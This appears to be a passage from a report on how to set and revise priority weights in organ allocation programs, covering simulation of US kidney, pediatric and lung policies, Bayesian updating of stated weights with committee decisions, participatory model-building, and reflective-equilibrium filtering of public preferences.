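The forecasts also depended on the records used. In this simulation, a weight of 10 percent gave a median distance of about 175 nautical miles. The registry's simulation, which used patients from 2018 and 2019, gave 353, and the actual figure in the first year was 385. A likely reason for the gap is that the first simulation used older records.

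Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, sped up the simulator for kidney allocation. Simulating one year of allocation used to take more than six hours, and their version takes about 15 seconds, so one computer could simulate 50,000 policies in about nine days instead of 34 years. They simulated that many and built a website where members of the kidney committee could study the results and search for policies that met their goals.

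Temple (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024*, describes how the committee reached that point. The AHP exercise informed the committee's first weights, and simulations showed the effects of those weights. The committee then wrote down its goals, including fewer deaths on the waiting list and smaller differences in transplant rates between races, regions and blood types. The researchers searched for weights that met these goals. The table compares some of the draft weights from April 2022 with two of the four policies they found.

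| Attribute | Draft, April 2022 | Optimised, no extra travel | Optimised, up to 25% more travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitisation | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Children | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Medical urgency | 15% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Past living donors | 15% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Proximity | 5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Waiting time | 10% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The new weights may be compatible with what participants in the AHP exercise wanted, even though participants put the urgent patient first and sensitisation now has four times the weight of urgency. The scale also changed, so most of the points for sensitisation now go to patients whose antibodies rule out more than 99.9 percent of donors, and a patient who could accept one donor in twenty gets few. Nobody can tell from the percentages alone whether the new weights match participants' priorities. To find out, the committee would have to show participants which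 patients move up and which move down.

Simulation also gave the committee a choice that the AHP exercise could not have revealed. With a weight of 15 percent for children, their kidneys travelled a median of 500 nautical miles. At about 12 percent, the distance fell to about 300, and children's access to transplants was still at least similar to what they have now. The committee decided against a cut, because it feared fewer transplants for children, and asked the public for its view. (The 10 percent in the table is close to what 15 percent becomes when the weight on sensitisation rises from 7 to 40 percent and the others shrink in proportion.)

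The figure of 500 miles rested on a guess that hospitals would accept kidneys from that far away, which they may not. When the researchers assumed that no hospital would accept a kidney from more than 250 miles away for a child, children received about as many transplants as under current policy, and kidneys traveled no farther than they do now.

The committee set six of its limits relative to current policy. For example, patients with blood type B had to receive at least as many transplants as they do now. Such limits protect people from sudden losses, but they also make the old rules a standard, though nobody has argued that they should be one. If the lung committee had capped travel at its old median, it could not have chosen the policy it did.

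This method works only if the simulator is good enough, and the first check is whether it reproduces historical data. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* reports a simulator that closely matched the historical waiting lists, transplants and predicted survival for 2006 to 2017. In the simulation, removing a programme for older patients shortened waits for younger adults and slightly improved survival, but reduced older patients' access. US pancreas models failed the same check on most questions, and HRSA reported that the pancreas committee would look for alternatives to simulation.

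### Stated priorities as a starting estimate

An analyst can use Bayesian statistics to combine the two sources into one number. The analyst treats the stated weight as a prior, or starting estimate, and updates it with recorded decisions.

Suppose patients and staff give urgency an average weight of 0.50, which the analyst considers uncertain by 0.10 either way. The transplant committee's log fits a weight of 0.30, with an uncertainty of s that shrinks as the log grows. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the combined weight is:

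(0.50/0.10² + 0.30/s²) / (1/0.10² + 1/s²)

| Decisions in the log | s | Combined weight, decisions taken at face value | Combined weight, allowing for habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

In the third column, the log gradually outweighs what people said, and patient B gets the liver every time. This would be right if the log measured the same thing more precisely. But s measures only how accurately the analyst knows the committee's habits, not how far those habits differ from what the committee, or anyone else, thinks ought to count.

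For the last column, the analyst assumes that habits typically differ from values by 0.20 and replaces s² with s² + 0.20². The weight then stays at or above 0.46 however long the log is, and patient A gets the liver.

The analyst cannot get the 0.20 from either source. Updating requires a probability for each decision under each possible weight, and assigning those probabilities already assumes that behaviour is evidence of value. When the unknown is a fact, such as the risk of death after a long journey, later deaths can show that the assumed probabilities were wrong, but no later record can show what the committee truly valued, which is the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

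The method is therefore easiest to defend when people stand by the decisions. The hospital could check that the survey and the log use the same scales, then update only on cases that the committee has reviewed and endorsed. It can use the method more freely for forecasts, for instance by starting from surgeons' guesses about how much damage a long journey does and updating them with survival records.

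### Letting people choose between a rule and a model

A person can also inspect two versions of their own priorities and pick one. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to choose a recipient for each donation, and the nearest organisation may not be the neediest. The participants were donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff.

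Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers fitted a model to the answers. Each participant also wrote an explicit rule that gave points for features such as distance and poverty. Participants then saw both the model and their rule and chose the one that represented them better. Most chose the model, largely because judging whole cases had made them weigh several features together.

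For each new donation, every participant's chosen model ranked the recipients. Borda count then combined the rankings by giving each recipient a point for every other recipient ranked below it. The groups had unequal say because participants thought the charity's staff should have the most.

Lee and colleagues reported that the result improved the fairness of the procedure and the distribution of food. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity had been making decisions. The project was small and involved only one organisation, so it is better evidence that the method is workable than that people elsewhere would prefer learned models.

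The choice turns a statistical estimate into something a person has endorsed, but the endorsement means little unless people see where the two versions disagree. If the surgeon's rule and her model agree on 90 percent of pairs, ten random pairs will contain only one disagreement on average, so the hospital should ask her specifically about pairs on which they disagree. It could also bring in the second source by adding a third version fitted to her recorded decisions.

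In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also combined contributors' models into a larger system. They approached 236 academics, collected 61 language models, and built systems from up to 32 of them. The best systems outperformed much larger single models. Contributors can withdraw their own models. However, the contributors were researchers, so the project tested the technique more than it tested public participation.

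### Testing preferences against ethical theory

People may endorse a model that is prejudiced. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argued that public preferences should not determine policy directly but should not be ignored either. Reflective equilibrium is a method that philosophers use to test their own views, by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. CREP applies it to a whole public:

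1. Researchers collect data on what people prefer, as the Moral Machine did for driverless cars.
2. They set aside preferences that appear to rest on prejudice or error.
3. They compare the rest with competing ethical principles and look for policies that fit both.
4. Where ethical theories reasonably disagree, public attitudes count for more. Where the theories agree, they count for less.

Three of the Moral Machine's results show how this could work. Several theories support the preference for saving more lives, so it would probably remain. The preference for people of higher status has little support and would probably be dropped. The preference for the young is harder to assess. Savulescu's later paper, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, discusses John Harris's "fair innings" argument that everyone should have the chance of a reasonably long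 life, perhaps about 70 years. Others hold that every life has an equal claim regardless of age. If both views are reasonable, the public's preference for the young would carry more weight.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's hybrid starts from principles and uses observation to apply them. CREP gives the public more influence because it lets preferences and principles correct each other. How much influence depends on whoever filters the preferences, since they decide which preferences are prejudiced and which disagreements are reasonable. Those judgments are often what people dispute, as with the German rule on age.

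Federal lawyers made Oregon drop a public survey from its Medicaid ranking, but they at least acted under a statute and gave a reason. A hospital that filters its own survey should likewise publish what it removed and why, and let the people who gave those answers respond.

Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compared CREP with referendums and noted that a direct vote appears to secure legitimacy but often gives a coarse result that misses people's reasoning. The hospital would have the same problem, because a vote for "more priority to urgent patients" does not choose between a weight of 0.5 and one of 0.6. CREP can remove attributes from the list or limit their weights, but the hospital would still need another method to set the remaining weights.

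### When a program learns from its own decisions

Once the program is running, its recommendations start to shape the records. Suppose the committee would give urgency a weight of 0.40 if left alone, but the program uses 0.60 by mistake. Busy members accept four recommendations in five without review, and decide the rest themselves. If the analyst refits the weight every year, and the fitted weight is roughly the average of the weights behind the decisions, the first new estimate is:

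0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56

The program then uses 0.56, and the next estimate is 0.53. Patients A and B tie at a weight of 0.417 (rounded to 0.42 earlier), so A keeps getting the liver until the twelfth refit, when the weight drops to 0.414. During those years, the log appears to confirm the program's weight because the program produced most of it.

The hospital can avoid this by having the committee decide a random sample of cases before seeing the recommendation, and fitting the weight only to those cases. Outcome records have a similar gap, because they cannot show how long patients the program passed over would have lived with a transplant.

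People also adapt to the rules. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) presents data showing that poorly aligned incentives are already harming US heart allocation, and calls for policies that anticipate strategic behaviour. In a public comment on OPTN's changes to lung allocation, Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution, pointed to an apparent rise in the share of patients who were in hospital when they received their transplant. He suggested that the score may encourage hospitals to list extremely ill patients and keep them listed. The rise is weak evidence for this, because giving priority to urgent patients would increase that share even if nobody changed their behaviour. But if he is right, responding to sicker patients by giving urgency more weight would strengthen the incentive that led hospitals to list them.

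Departures from a program's recommendations can also make its effects harder to measure. OPTN acknowledged that out-of-sequence placements may have confounded its monitoring of patients with blood type O, and its board decided to improve compliance before adjusting the points for blood type again. The hospital should therefore record what the program recommended, what the committee did, and why the two differed.

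### When to ask people again

Some new facts change the forecasts but not the weights. If a machine keeps livers fresh on long journeys, the hospital should update its forecasts of damage. It needs to ask people about their values again only if they originally weighted miles, because that weight included their guess about the damage. Other reasons to ask again are a change in the attributes or their scales, a new group of affected people, and results that participants did not expect.

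The hospital could also survey a small panel every year, but it should not react to every change. If panelists' weights have a standard deviation of 0.20, the averages of two separate panels of 100 people will typically differ by about 0.03 by chance. A move from 0.50 to 0.53 is therefore no reason to change the program, but a move to 0.60 would justify a full consultation.

Gros and colleagues proposed a permanent arrangement for automated vehicles, called the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop. It connects four smaller loops:

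- **Design** turns people's preferences into rules for the vehicle.
- **Governance** checks the rules against the law and moral limits.
- **Development** builds the system and tests it.
- **Operation** manages the vehicle in use and sends what it learns back to the other three.

The proposal is useful partly because objections can change the structure of the utility function as well as its weights. For instance, if people keep rejecting decisions that involve responsibility, the function may need a new attribute, or responsibility may need to count differently for children. Gros and colleagues have not yet tested this process of feedback and revision. The explanations they plan to give for the vehicle's decisions could persuade people as well as inform them. Showing some participants the decisions without explanations would help measure this effect. The proposal also does not specify who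 decides when the public and the regulators disagree.

The new weights in the 2026 lung changes were already in use while public comment on them stayed open until July 3, according to HRSA (2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) joined others in asking why officials had overruled the lung committee. Lung program directors in California and Washington urged OPTN to suspend the change and use its normal process of modelling and consultation.

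Acting first can be right in an emergency, and the expiry date limits the damage if the change was a mistake. OPTN also plans monthly figures and detailed quarterly reports comparing five periods, starting before the 2023 score. This monitoring can show how the new weights affected deaths and distances, but OPTN would have to ask people whether they accept the trade-off.

The best procedure depends on whether the hospital trusts its past decisions, whether it can reach the people affected, how much time it has, and how easily it could reverse a mistake.

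| Past decisions trusted? | Affected people reachable? | Time available | Mistakes reversible? | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes | A year or more | No | Ask people for goals, simulate many sets of weights, test the favourites against ethical principles, and let an accountable body choose |
| Yes | Yes | Months | Yes | Start from stated weights and update them with decisions that people endorse |
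| No | Yes | Months | Yes | Let people choose between a rule they wrote and a model of their answers, then combine their choices |
| Yes | Not yet | Weeks | Yes | Use weights fitted to past decisions, with an expiry date and a consultation before it |
| No | No | Weeks | No | Leave the decisions to people who must give reasons for them |
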